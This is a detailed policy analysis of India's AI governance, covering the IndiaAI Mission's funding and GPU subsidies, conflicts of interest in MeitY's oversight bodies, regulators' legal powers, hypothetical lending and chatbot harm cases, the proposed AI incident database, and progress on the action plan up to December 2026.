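Of the three oversight bodies, only the AI Safety Institute (AISI) is part of the IndiaAI Mission. MeitY did not mention the Mission in the memoranda that created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC). But MeitY runs the Mission and also supplies the chairs of both bodies, so the ministry that spends public money on AI also leads the work of judging AI's risks.

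### The Mission and its seven pillars

The Cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024. Its outlay is 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) over five years, according to Sahdev's 2026 article in The Pioneer, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, manages the Mission. MeitY set up the corporation as a not-for-profit company, so the Mission has its own staff but remains under the ministry's control.

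The Mission has seven components, usually called pillars. MeitY gave Parliament these targets for them, printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026):

| Pillar | What it pays for | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Subsidised use of AI chips | At least 10,000 chips, plus a government cluster of 3,000 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 15 to 20 models |
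| Datasets Platform | Public data prepared for AI | Data units in 50 ministries and departments |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for public services | 25 projects |
| FutureSkills | Scholarships and training labs | 13,500 students and 570 labs |
| Startup Financing | Capital for young companies | 1,050 start-ups |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Research and tools for safer AI | The AISI, with tools and checklists |

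The AISI's pillar is the only one concerned mainly with risk. MeitY's two targets for the pillar in 2025-26 were a framework for ethical AI and eight Indian-made tools. The targets did not include setting up the institute or testing any model.

### Computing power and models

The Guidelines list 38,231 graphics processors (GPUs) as of 31 August 2025. The official summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* from February 2026 still gave the number as more than 38,000, with a new target of 100,000. Sahdev also used the figure of more than 38,000 in August. The government was seeking another 10,000 GPUs in October, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

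Private companies own and run most of these chips, and the Mission pays part of the cost when an Indian start-up or researcher uses one. Users pay about 65 rupees an hour, according to Sahdev, while the average lowest bid from the companies in the first three rounds was nearly 115 rupees.

A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Figures that the government gave Parliament in August support this. It had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running day and night could provide that in about ten days. The total may leave out the much larger allocations to companies training foundation models, but it is still small for a national facility.

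In response, MeitY plans to encourage the companies to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. It has also changed the terms of the latest bidding round so that the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as people apply. At 115 rupees an hour, running 10,000 chips continuously for five years would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the Mission's outlay. The government should pay less than that, since users will cover part of the cost and long contracts are usually cheaper. But it will now bear the loss if the chips stand idle, which gives MeitY a financial reason to want more AI use.

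Support for models has grown faster. The Mission was backing four start-ups in August 2025 and had selected 20 proposals a year later: 12 for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. Models already released include two from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a multilingual family from BharatGen. The Mission has therefore selected enough models to meet its target, but too few of them are finished.

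### Budget and spending

By the end of 2025 the Mission had spent less than 3% of its five-year outlay, although more than a third of that period had passed. India's financial year starts on 1 April, and the amounts below are in billions of rupees.

| Financial year | MeitY's request | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 2025-26 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 by 31 December 2025 |
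| 2026-27 | 20.0 | 10.0 | – | – |

Even if the Mission spent all of its revised 2025-26 budget and its full 2026-27 allocation, it would have used less than a fifth of its outlay with two years left.

MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the early work had gone into setting up institutions, consulting people and writing operational guidelines, and that spending had picked up in recent months. That is a plausible explanation for low spending in the first year. Weak demand for GPUs probably explains some of the low spending after that, because the government pays for the chips largely as people use them.

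The MPs criticised MeitY for spending only 32% of the revised 2025-26 budget by December and asked it to explain why. They also raised concerns about the development of an Indian model, the cost of hardware, supply delays, and the power and water that data centres consume. They wanted MeitY to consult academics, environmentalists and budget experts. They did not discuss the safety pillar in their observations on the Mission.

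The ministry's budget covers the whole IndiaAI Mission in a single line, so it gives little detail about how the money is divided. Sahdev cites an estimate by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, that computing subsidies make up more than 40% of the Mission's allocation. That is at least 41 billion rupees, about 200 times the safety pillar's 205 million.

Computing costs far more than research grants, so a large gap is expected. But a lack of money does not explain why the safety budget is so small. At the end of December 2025, the unspent part of that year's revised budget was about 26 times the safety pillar's budget for all five years. MeitY could ask to move money between pillars, though it would probably need approval.

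Sahdev argues that a government should subsidise what would not happen without public money. Computing fails this test, he says, because competition makes it cheaper every year, so he would spend more on datasets in Indian languages. His test also favours safety work, because foreign developers have little commercial reason to find out whether their models give dangerous advice in a language such as Santali.

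### Who pays, reports to and advises whom

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* clearly place the AISI within the Mission but are less clear about whom it would answer to. MeitY did not clarify this in April 2026, when it created the AIGEG without mentioning the AISI, the TPEC or any source of funding.

| Line | What it would carry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY to the Mission | Money and control | MeitY's budget |
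| Mission to the AISI | Money, through the safety pillar | The Guidelines put the AISI in the Mission; it has no published budget of its own |
| AISI to the Mission | Reports on its work | **Not stated** |
| AISI to the AIGEG and the TPEC | Risk assessments, updates on industry compliance, policy recommendations | The Guidelines, for the proposed AIGG; not repeated in the AIGEG memorandum |
| TPEC to the AIGEG | Expert advice | The Guidelines and the TPEC memorandum |
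| AIGEG to the AISI | Requests or instructions | **Not stated** |
| AIGEG to the Mission | Oversight, or a say in funding | **Not stated** |
| MeitY to the AIGEG and the TPEC | Money | **Not stated** |
| AIGEG to the Cabinet or Parliament | Reports | **Not stated** |

The most important gap is the lack of a formal link from the AIGEG to the Mission. The group has to oversee national AI governance initiatives, which include the Mission's safety pillar, but a chip subsidy is harder to describe as AI governance. Officials expected the group to steer most AI funding, but MeitY did not write this into the group's terms of reference. Without a written rule, the Mission's managers can treat the group's views on spending as suggestions.

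The lack of a stated line of authority from the AIGEG to the AISI could cause trouble sooner. If the Chief Economic Adviser wanted the institute to test a hiring tool, he could raise it at a meeting of the group, but the group has no stated right to order the test and the AISI has no stated duty to do it. In practice, the request would go through MeitY, which has authority over the institute and convenes the group.

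### The same people in several roles

MeitY relied on the Mission's staff to write the Guidelines. Four of the eleven people listed on the drafting committee had roles in the Mission. Kavita Bhatia was then its chief operating officer, Kalika Bali was its adviser on safe and trusted AI, and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan was a deputy general manager at IndiaAI. Abhishek Singh, listed as an additional secretary at MeitY, was also the Mission's chief executive at the time.

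Few people in government knew as much as the committee's four Mission officials about how Indian start-ups were building models, or what the Mission's safety researchers could deliver. These officials also had an interest in the committee's recommendations, which included "empowering" the Mission to increase AI adoption and giving the AI Safety Institute adequate resources. Both recommendations may be right, but with four Mission officials as members, it would have been awkward for the committee to conclude that the institute belonged outside the Mission.

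The overlap probably continued after the drafting. MeitY sent copies of the AIGEG memorandum to the group's members and a few ministry offices, including one marked "GC (KB)". The initials match those of Bhatia, the Mission's former operations chief, so she was probably the recipient.

The bodies and the Mission overlap most in their senior leadership. Vaishnaw is responsible for the Mission and chairs the AIGEG. Krishnan sits on both the AIGEG and the TPEC, and in February 2026 he led the officials who answered MPs' questions about the ministry's budget, including the Mission's. The two people who run the AIGEG's discussions of whether India is moving too fast with AI are also responsible for the programme meant to speed it up.

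### MeitY as promoter and overseer

The drafting committee explicitly made MeitY responsible for the "overall adoption and regulation of AI systems". This follows from the ministry's existing work in the wider electronics and IT industry, where it describes its focus as development, promotion and regulation.

Krishnan argued for keeping the roles together in his foreword to the Guidelines. He called safety the foundation of all the Mission's pillars and warned that without it, the work on infrastructure and applications could set back adoption. For example, a hospital that has had a bad experience with one diagnostic tool may refuse others. On this view, a ministry that wants people to use AI has a strong reason to make it safe.

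Housing the AISI in the same ministry as the Mission also has practical advantages. The Mission already deals with the developers of 20 supported models, so the AISI could examine these before release, when faults are easier to fix. It could run the tests on the Mission's idle GPUs. An institute in another ministry would have to negotiate access to the models and the GPUs, and its findings might reach the developers too late to change anything. Britain has a similar arrangement, with its AI Security Institute inside the ministry that promotes the AI industry.

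The argument works best when safety and adoption call for the same decision, but they can conflict just before a launch. Suppose the AISI finds that a Mission-funded model gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil, two weeks before the minister is due to present it. A delay would protect public trust in the long run, but in the short run it would embarrass the ministry, hurt a company in which the government may hold equity, and leave the Mission further behind its targets. The same managers would be responsible for funding both the model and the institute, and nothing in the Guidelines or the memoranda requires them to publish the result or stay out of the decision.

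A dispute in November 2026 showed how the ministry's interests can overlap, although it concerned the use of public support rather than safety. Sarvam, one of the first four start-ups backed by the Mission, faced an online backlash after it began selling access to Chinese AI models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The government denied that the company had misused the Mission's support. It said the support was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam said its commercial platform ran on GPUs bought with private investment.

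The explanation may well be correct. But the government had chosen Sarvam, paid for some of its computing and presented its models as a success, so it had reasons to find nothing wrong. An outside auditor who reached the same conclusion would have been more convincing. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argued in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that a company receiving public support must remain accountable for the capabilities it was expected to develop. They thought the larger problem was that India backs a few selected companies without building the industry around them. This approach worsens the government's conflict of interest, because the fewer companies it supports, the more it depends on each one succeeding.

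The conflict would worsen if the government steered customers towards the models it funds. It may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid advanced foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). There are good security reasons to do so, since a foreign supplier can withdraw access or come under pressure from its own government. But the fact that a model is Indian is not evidence that it is reliable. Someone would have to test the Indian models before the armed forces used them, and if the AISI did this, the Mission would be certifying models it had funded for some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

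India has separated such roles before. In the 1990s the Department of Telecommunications ran most of the telephone network and also licensed the private companies that competed with it. Parliament created TRAI as a separate body in 1997. MeitY's position is less extreme because it does not sell AI services, but it funds some of the companies that do, and it will soon hold years of computing time that it needs people to use.

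A smaller change could solve much of the problem. The AISI could send its test results on a Mission-funded model to the Mission and every AIGEG member at the same time, as with the TPEC's advice. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who has no stake in the model, could then judge the results, and the AISI would keep its access to the Mission's developers and chips.

### Existing safeguards

Some checks on MeitY already exist, but they mostly concern money and would not reveal whether a model is safe. The finance ministry gave the Mission half of what MeitY requested for 2026-27. MPs question MeitY about its spending every year, and it must report within three months on what it has done about their recommendations. It accepted eight of the twelve recommendations in their 2025 report and gave interim answers to the other four.

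The most important safeguard is that regulators such as the RBI keep their own powers, whatever MeitY thinks of a model it has funded. This protection is weaker for personal data. The Data Protection Board should investigate if a start-up funded by MeitY trains its model on personal data without permission, but the board gets its own money through MeitY's budget. MeitY asked for 200 million rupees for the board for 2026-27 and received half. By the end of December, the board had spent nothing in 2025-26.

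## Who can act when an AI system causes harm?

Only a court or a body with powers granted by Parliament can force a company to fix a harmful AI system. The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) have no such powers. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the securities regulator SEBI and the cybersecurity agency CERT-In do, each within its own field. The Data Protection Board has legal powers but still had no members in mid-November 2026.

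### What an office memorandum can do

A ministry can set up a committee without a law. It can appoint members, give them tasks and tell its own officials to help them. But it needs a law to take away somebody's rights or impose a penalty.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of India's *State of Madhya Pradesh and Ors. Vs. Thakur Bharat Singh* (1967). In April 1963 the state government ordered Bharat Singh to stay out of Raipur district, live in the town of Jhabua and report to the police there twice a day. The court found the legal provision behind the forced residence void. The state argued that it could give such orders even without a valid law, because its legislature had the power to pass one. The court disagreed, holding that any government act that harms a person must "be supported by some legislative authority".

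The state had relied on a 1955 case in which the court let Punjab publish school textbooks without a specific law. The judges explained that Punjab had only gone into business. Private publishers lost customers they had no legal right to keep. Creating the AIGEG resembles publishing the textbooks, since it takes nothing from anyone. A fine, or an order to hand over a model's test results, would be more like the order against Bharat Singh, and MeitY cited no Act in its memorandum that could support either.

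A memorandum also ranks below rules made under an Act. The Supreme Court of India (1989) held that executive instructions can fill a gap in such rules but cannot replace them. In 2022 it ruled that a public employer's statutory recruitment regulations took precedence over an office memorandum on promotions, according to SCC Online's *Whether promotion scheme implemented by office memorandum supersedes recruitment regulations* (2022). Both cases concerned government jobs, but the same reasoning would apply if the AIGEG told SEBI to disregard a SEBI regulation.

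The government can give orders to some regulators, but only under the Acts that govern them. The RBI Act, for example, lets the central government issue directions to the bank in the public interest after consulting its governor. If the AIGEG wanted the RBI to make lenders test their AI for fairness, it could raise the idea with its two members from the finance ministry, but only the government could issue a binding direction under the RBI Act.

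The Guidelines are non-binding and have no more legal force than the memorandum, so they cannot displace a rule that rests on a statute. A stockbroker that follows the Guidelines but breaks a SEBI rule is still liable. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a research group, wrote that the Guidelines supersede earlier frameworks from SEBI, the telecom regulator and the Competition Commission, though not formally. That may be a fair account of the government's priorities.

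MeitY has proposed amending the IT Rules to require online intermediaries to follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). An intermediary that ignored them could lose its legal immunity for content posted by users. MeitY would have to issue each advisory in writing, give its legal basis and specify which intermediaries it covers. Public comments closed on 7 May 2026, and the law firm still listed the amendment as a draft in July. If MeitY adopts it, the ministry could reissue an AIGEG guideline as an advisory that intermediaries would have to follow. The amendment would not affect a bank deciding on loans, because the bank is not acting as an intermediary.

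### Which powers are in force

The annexes to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* list laws and regulators that already apply to AI. Most of the powers are much older than the Guidelines.

| Body | What it can do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RBI | Inspect banks, demand their records, give binding directions and impose fines | In force; the AI-specific measures its committee proposed in 2025 were recommendations |
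| SEBI | Do much the same for stockbrokers, exchanges and funds | In force |
| CERT-In | Require reports of cybersecurity incidents within six hours | In force since 2022 |
| Central Consumer Protection Authority | Penalise misleading claims about AI products and order corrective advertising | In force |
| Data Protection Board | Investigate misuse of personal data and impose fines | Exists in law, but had no members on 14 November |
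| Courts | Award damages, order a company to stop and strike down unlawful government action | In force, but somebody has to bring a case |

MeitY invited applications for the Data Protection Board's chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days to apply. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reports that a ministry official said the appointments "had not been finalised" as of 14 November.

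On that same day, the government announced that companies could register as consent managers, services through which people give and withdraw permission to use their data (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). The applications go to the Board (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026), which had nobody in office to decide on them. According to *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026), courts had also begun referring people to the Board. A court could therefore send someone whose data a company had misused to a regulator with nobody in office.

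Appointing members would solve only part of the problem, because most of the Act's duties on companies do not take effect until May 2027 under the timetable MeitY notified in November 2025.

CERT-In is better equipped to act. In July 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house of Parliament that 1,470 people from 345 organisations had taken part in CERT-In's cybersecurity exercises, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep their system logs for 180 days.

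But a model can do a lot of harm without anyone attacking it. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that Indian law concentrates on cybersecurity and data breaches and leaves out failures such as bias or declining performance. Avinash Agarwal works at the Department of Telecommunications and sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines. Ministry sources told Business Standard in autumn 2026 that AI incidents already had to be reported, but given the paper's finding, this is true of cyberattacks and not of a model that merely gets things wrong.

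### A bank that rejects applicants from one region

Suppose a private bank buys an AI system to decide on small loans. The system approves 60% of applicants nationally but only 35% of those from one region, though their incomes and repayment records are similar. The vendor trained it on data from a year when floods caused many defaults there, and the model learned to treat the region's postcodes as a sign of risk.

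A shopkeeper whom the bank refuses a loan can complain, but she may see no reason to, because she knows only about her own refusal and not the wider pattern. The RBI's fair-practice rules have long required banks to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing, but a reason such as "low credit score" wouldn't show her whether her postcode affected the decision. If the bank dismisses her complaint, she can take it to the RBI's ombudsman free of charge. That may not help, because the 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded disputes about a bank's commercial judgement, and the bank would argue that refusing a loan is a commercial judgement.

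The bank could find the pattern itself by comparing approval rates across regions, but it does not have to unless the RBI has required it. The Guidelines describe fairness audits of AI credit scoring as an expected addition to the RBI's 2022 digital lending rules, so lenders may not have to carry them out yet. A careful bank would compare the rates anyway, since it is also losing good customers.

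If several people complain, or a journalist notices the pattern, the RBI can investigate, but it does not have to. Once it asks for records, the bank must provide them. If the RBI orders a correction, the bank must make it and cannot shift responsibility to the vendor. The RBI could also impose a fine, although its AI committee recommended tolerance towards first-time or one-off errors.

The RBI would have to decide which rule the bank had broken, which is difficult because India has no general law against discrimination by private lenders. The Constitution forbids the state to discriminate by place of birth, which could help a customer of a government-owned bank, but living in a region is not the same as being born there. The RBI would probably rely on its rules about fair treatment and transparency in lending.

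CERT-In would not be involved, because nobody attacked the system. If someone had tampered with the training data to cause the rejections, CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule would apply.

The bank could next record the failure in an AI incidents database, though the Guidelines do not require this. A form in the RBI (2025) committee's report on AI in finance shows what a bank might submit. The bank would tick "Credit Decisioning", name the model and the vendor, and explain what the system should have done and what it did instead. It would also rate the impact as low, moderate or high, give a suspected cause and describe its response. The RBI could make this form compulsory for banks without waiting for a national database.

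The RBI might then ask the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to find out why the system rejected so many people. The RBI doesn't have to ask, and the institute has no stated duty to agree. As a fairly simple test, the institute could take 1,000 rejected applications from the region, change only the postcode and run them through the model again. If the model approved 200 of them, the postcode had caused those 200 rejections. The region's true effect could be larger, because the model might also infer the region from an applicant's language or employer. The institute would need the model and the applications, and only the RBI could make the bank hand them over.

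If the AISI found that other lenders used the same product, it could tell the TPEC. The TPEC could then brief the AIGEG on the risk and point out that lenders have no clear duty to test for regional bias. Identifying such gaps is one of the TPEC's tasks, but MeitY set no deadline for it, so the briefing is optional in practice.

The AIGEG could respond with a guideline asking all lenders to compare approval rates by region before they deploy a system. Issuing the guideline and following it would both be voluntary. The RBI could turn the advice into a direction that binds every bank.

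The work of the AISI, the TPEC and the AIGEG would not get the shopkeeper her loan, though it might protect applicants at other banks a year or two later. The bank would reopen her case only if it chose to review its past refusals, or if the RBI or a court ordered it to.

### A chatbot that belongs to no sector

The bank at least has a regulator with power over it. Suppose instead that a popular free chatbot starts giving false numbers in its Marathi answers after an update. It gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, an investor the wrong fee for a fund, and a farmer the wrong amount of pesticide.

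SEBI could act against a stockbroker that had built the chatbot into its app, but not against the developer, and it could not help an investor who used the chatbot directly. The Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines on AI in health care call for human oversight and bias audits, but they are written for researchers and health care providers, not for a company whose chatbot a patient consults at home.

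The Central Consumer Protection Authority is more promising because it covers every sector. It could penalise the developer for advertising the chatbot as reliable when it wasn't. But consumer law mainly protects people who pay for a service, and most of these users paid nothing. The developer would also point to its warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

MeitY's draft amendment would be of limited help because its sanction is the loss of an intermediary's immunity, and the Guidelines take the view that this immunity would not apply to many AI systems that generate their own content. The developers of those systems would have no immunity to lose. The labelling rules that MeitY introduced in 2026 don't help either, since labelling an answer as AI-generated does not correct a wrong dose.

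Coordination would help at this point. If the health, finance and agriculture authorities each received about a dozen complaints, each might treat them as isolated mistakes. The AIGEG could ask for all the complaints, notice that they involved the same chatbot, language and week, and conclude that the update was probably to blame. It would have to request them itself, because no sectoral regulator sits on it. The group could then choose one ministry to deal with the developer and ask the AISI to run one test instead of three. The government could also stop using the chatbot in its own offices without a new law.

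Many developers would fix the fault as soon as they received clear evidence of it, because wrong medical doses would hurt their business. In those cases, the AIGEG would have done its job well without any legal power.

But if the developer called the errors rare and refused to withdraw the update or share its records, the group could do nothing more on its own. A patient could sue, but would have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the injury, and much of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. MeitY's planned AI law could fix this by naming an authority for general-purpose models and giving it the power to demand records and order corrections.

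### The AI incidents database

Both cases depend on somebody noticing a pattern, which the proposed AI incidents database is meant to help with. The Guidelines describe a central system that can search smaller databases run by sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies. Companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals could submit reports. The committee also wanted the system to hold classified information about AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation in secure storage.

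The India AI Governance Guidelines keep the proposed database of AI incidents separate from the complaints systems they recommend for companies. A complaints system is supposed to help the person who was harmed, while the database would help the government learn which harms are common and what causes them.

The local databases must share a format, or "schema". Otherwise, a search for biased decisions could miss a case that one regulator had filed under "customer error". The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a draft format for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* described a similar plan for reporting failures in telecoms, power and energy to a central database.

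The regulators will also have to agree on what an incident is, and the Guidelines contain two definitions. The main text uses one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which requires that an AI system has led to actual harm. The glossary's definition also includes malfunctions and unexpected behaviour that could cause harm. If the bank had discovered the postcode problem during testing, before rejecting anyone, the failure would count as an incident only under the glossary's definition. The broader definition is more useful because other banks could learn from the mistake before a customer is harmed.

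The Guidelines do not specify who would run the central database. *AI Incident Reporting*, a proposal from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, includes a dedicated database authority. Ravindran led the drafting of the Guidelines and co-wrote an incident reporting framework that they cite, so his committee probably knew of this option.

The database was still a plan in the Principal Scientific Adviser's January 2026 white paper on AI governance, according to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). The government had not announced a launch by early December. The database is not necessarily late, because the action plan scheduled only the groundwork for the short term and the working database for the medium term. But the government is now preparing an AI law without the evidence of harm that the database was supposed to supply.

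One objection is that companies will not report their own failures. A bank breaks no AI-specific rule by staying silent about regional bias. If it admits the bias, it risks lawsuits, bad publicity and an RBI inspection, while most of the benefit goes to its competitors' customers.

The committee proposed protecting confidentiality and letting companies report "without the threat of penalties". This may work for minor faults and near misses, which carry little risk of punishment. MeitY alone cannot keep that promise when the harm is serious. A memorandum cannot suspend the RBI's power to fine a bank or stop a court from ordering the bank to disclose its report. Each regulator would have to agree not to use voluntary reports against the companies that file them, or Parliament would have to legislate. Complete immunity would also be a mistake, because a company could escape a deserved fine by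 reporting the problem before the regulator found it.

Voluntary reports can also mislead. If one bank has ten failures and reports them all, while another has 40 and reports four, the more honest bank appears to have more than twice as many failures. The database could still show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are or which companies are the most careless.

Reports from the public would fill some of the gaps, but people can only report what they notice. The patient who took the wrong dose might realise that the chatbot was at fault, but the shopkeeper might never learn that software had made the decision about her loan.

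The objection is therefore right about serious harm, and some of the people behind the Guidelines seem to agree. Agarwal and his co-author recommend mandatory reporting of high-risk AI failures in telecoms, and Ravindran called for mandatory incident reporting in September 2026. Aviation combines the two approaches by requiring airlines to report accidents while letting pilots in many countries report near misses in confidence.

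India could begin the same way in sectors that already have strong regulators. The RBI could require banks to report serious AI failures, SEBI could do the same for stockbrokers, and both could accept confidential reports of smaller problems. Neither would need a new AI law or a decision by the AIGEG, though they would need to agree on a format. The developer of the Marathi chatbot has no such regulator, so its reports would remain voluntary.

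## What had been delivered by December 2026?

By early December 2026, MeitY had created the coordinating group and the expert committee, the first two of eleven items on the Guidelines' short-term action list. The government had started work on at least six others. No public record of a meeting or decision by the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) had been found, and a promised consultation paper on AI regulation was four weeks late.

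### The short-term action list

The action plan in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* has no dates, so none of its items can strictly be late. But the plan was more than a year old by December, and Ravindran's committee had put these eleven items first. "Unconfirmed" in the table means it is unclear whether the government has produced anything. Officials may have an unpublished draft.

| Item | Status | Evidence |
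|---|---|---|
| Coordinating group | Done | MeitY set up the AIGEG on 13 April 2026 |
| Expert committee | Done | MeitY set up the TPEC on the same day |
| Frameworks for assessing and classifying risk | Unconfirmed | The IndiaAI Mission funds research on risk assessment, according to IANS, but that is not a national framework |
| Analysis of gaps in the law | Begun | MeitY is preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation |
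| Voluntary frameworks | Begun | The AI Impact Summit produced commitments on frontier AI in February |
| Master circular of applicable laws | Unconfirmed | The Guidelines have an annex of relevant laws, which is not a circular |
| Groundwork for the incidents database and complaints systems | Begun | The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has drafted a reporting format |
| Liability rules | Unsettled in mid-2026 | The junior IT minister told Parliament that the legal status of chatbots depends on the service |
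| Access to data, computing power and models | Begun | The government is seeking more GPUs, according to The New Indian Express |
| Training for citizens and regulators | Begun | The Mission pays for scholarships and training labs; training for regulators is unconfirmed |
| Safety tools | Begun | The Mission has 13 research projects |

The two finished items were also the easiest, since each needed only an order from the ministry.

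The risk framework matters because the committee wanted safeguards to depend on the level of risk. Low-risk uses might need only a transparency report and a way to complain, while high-risk uses in fields such as health might need more. An app that reminds patients to take their pills is clearly low-risk and one that changes the dose by itself is clearly high-risk, but an app that suggests a new dose for a doctor to approve could be either. Without an official framework, the company has to classify its own app, and it has a financial reason to choose the lower category.

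The committee named six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It did not rank particular uses of AI by risk. The AIGEG's task is to sort uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", but this scheme measures how ready India is for a use, not how much harm the use could do. India might have the data and skills to use software that identifies faces in a crowd, and the software might threaten few jobs, yet it could still be a serious danger to privacy.

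Part of the legal gap analysis began before the Guidelines came out. In April 2025, for example, the department responsible for industrial policy set up a committee on AI and copyright. MeitY's consultation paper could be the first broad account of where the ministry thinks existing law falls short. However, the minister and his secretary have already said India needs a law, so they seem to have reached their conclusion before publishing the analysis behind it.

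The committee wanted voluntary frameworks to offer rewards as well as commitments. It suggested access to regulatory sandboxes, official certificates or ratings, technical help, and venture capital for companies that take a responsible approach. Public contracts could also serve as a reward. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reported that the government would choose a panel of companies to bid for AI projects in central and state departments. If MeitY required safety commitments from every company on the panel, it would give them a commercial reason to adopt "voluntary" measures without needing a new law.

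The master circular should be fairly quick to write, because the committee did much of the legal research for its annexes. The choice of author may delay it, however. The committee suggested that institutions such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) explain how existing laws apply to AI, but the AISI had still not been formally constituted in October 2026. A technical institute is also an odd choice for interpreting statutes. MeitY's own lawyers could probably write the circular sooner.

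Liability is much harder. The committee favoured a graded system, in which a company's responsibility depends on what it did, how much risk it could foresee, and how carefully it acted. For example, an insurer's chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that her policy covers an operation. The insurer should bear most of the cost if it ignored the developer's warning about such mistakes, but the developer should if it hid poor test results. The principle is sensible, but a court would still need a rule for dividing the cost when both companies had been a little careless.

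The government has made more visible progress on infrastructure, partly because the Mission started earlier. By August 2025, its data platform, AIKosh, offered 1,500 datasets and 217 AI models from 34 organisations. In October 2026, Vaishnaw said the first tender for additional GPUs would be for 5,000, according to The New Indian Express.

Its newest plan for data was less advanced. In July the government was still considering a pilot of "data trusts" at IIT Hyderabad, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). Each trust would give AI developers controlled access to good Indian datasets from one sector. A hospital that would never publish its scans might share them through a trust that checks who wants to use them and why.

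The Guidelines contain one loose deadline, which is outside the action plan. The committee wrote that MeitY "may" publish a schedule for complying with its accountability measures "in the next 9-12 months". These measures include transparency reports, self-certification, and hearings at which regulators or MPs question companies about their voluntary efforts. It is unclear whether MeitY had that long to publish the schedule or companies had that long to comply. Either way, the period ended on 5 November 2026 if counted from the release of the Guidelines.

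The word "may" meant MeitY did not have to publish the schedule, and whether it did is unconfirmed. A schedule would still be useful, because companies would know when regulators expect their first transparency reports, and regulators would have a date after which they could reasonably ask why a report is missing.

### The AIGEG since April

NeGD calls the AIGEG India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. By early December there was no known public record of its meetings, decisions or sub-groups. The group may well have met, since MeitY's order does not require it to publish anything, and ministers may have told Parliament more in written answers.

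The lack of published output is stronger evidence of inaction on some tasks than on others. Ministries often settle their differences in private, so the AIGEG could be coordinating policy without any public record. It could also be classifying AI uses internally to help decide what to fund. But it cannot issue guidelines to companies in secret, because companies have to read them to follow them. Its ten-year roadmap also requires work with industry, so some of that work should eventually become visible.

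The officials who spoke to Aryan in April were more specific. They wanted the group to consult on which kinds of job AI would affect, and to make retraining a priority. A serious consultation would have to include employers and workers, who would have no obvious reason to keep it quiet. It is too early to judge the group by the AI projects the officials wanted it to fund, because they allowed 12 to 18 months for results, which means until at least April 2027.

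The group also has a low profile in the press. When IANS reported the plan for a consultation paper on 8 October, it mentioned a coordinating group and an expert committee only as bodies the Guidelines had proposed, without saying that both had existed for almost six months. One news story is weak evidence of inactivity, but reporters would probably know more about a group under a Cabinet minister if it regularly announced decisions.

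### Deepfakes and the labelling rules

Deepfakes are a useful test of the new bodies because Ravindran's committee asked those bodies to review the rules on content authentication. The committee called deepfakes a "growing menace" that required immediate action. It also wanted a separate group of experts from government, industry, universities and standards bodies to develop global standards.

MeitY's final labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on 20 February 2026, more than seven weeks before the AIGEG and the TPEC existed. MeitY had published the draft rules in October 2025, shortly before it released the Guidelines. According to IAPP, the rules introduced the legal term "synthetically generated information" and required online platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content. The New Indian Express reported that platforms have three hours to remove AI-generated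 content that a court or a competent authority flags.

A three-hour deadline can make a real difference, because a fake video of a bank's chief executive admitting to huge losses could start a run on the bank in an afternoon. But the three hours start only once an authority or a court has acted, and an ordinary victim may need days to reach that point. The Bombay High Court was still criticising platforms over deepfakes in August, six months after the rules took effect. The short deadline also makes it hard for a platform to challenge a mistaken order, such as one against obvious satire.

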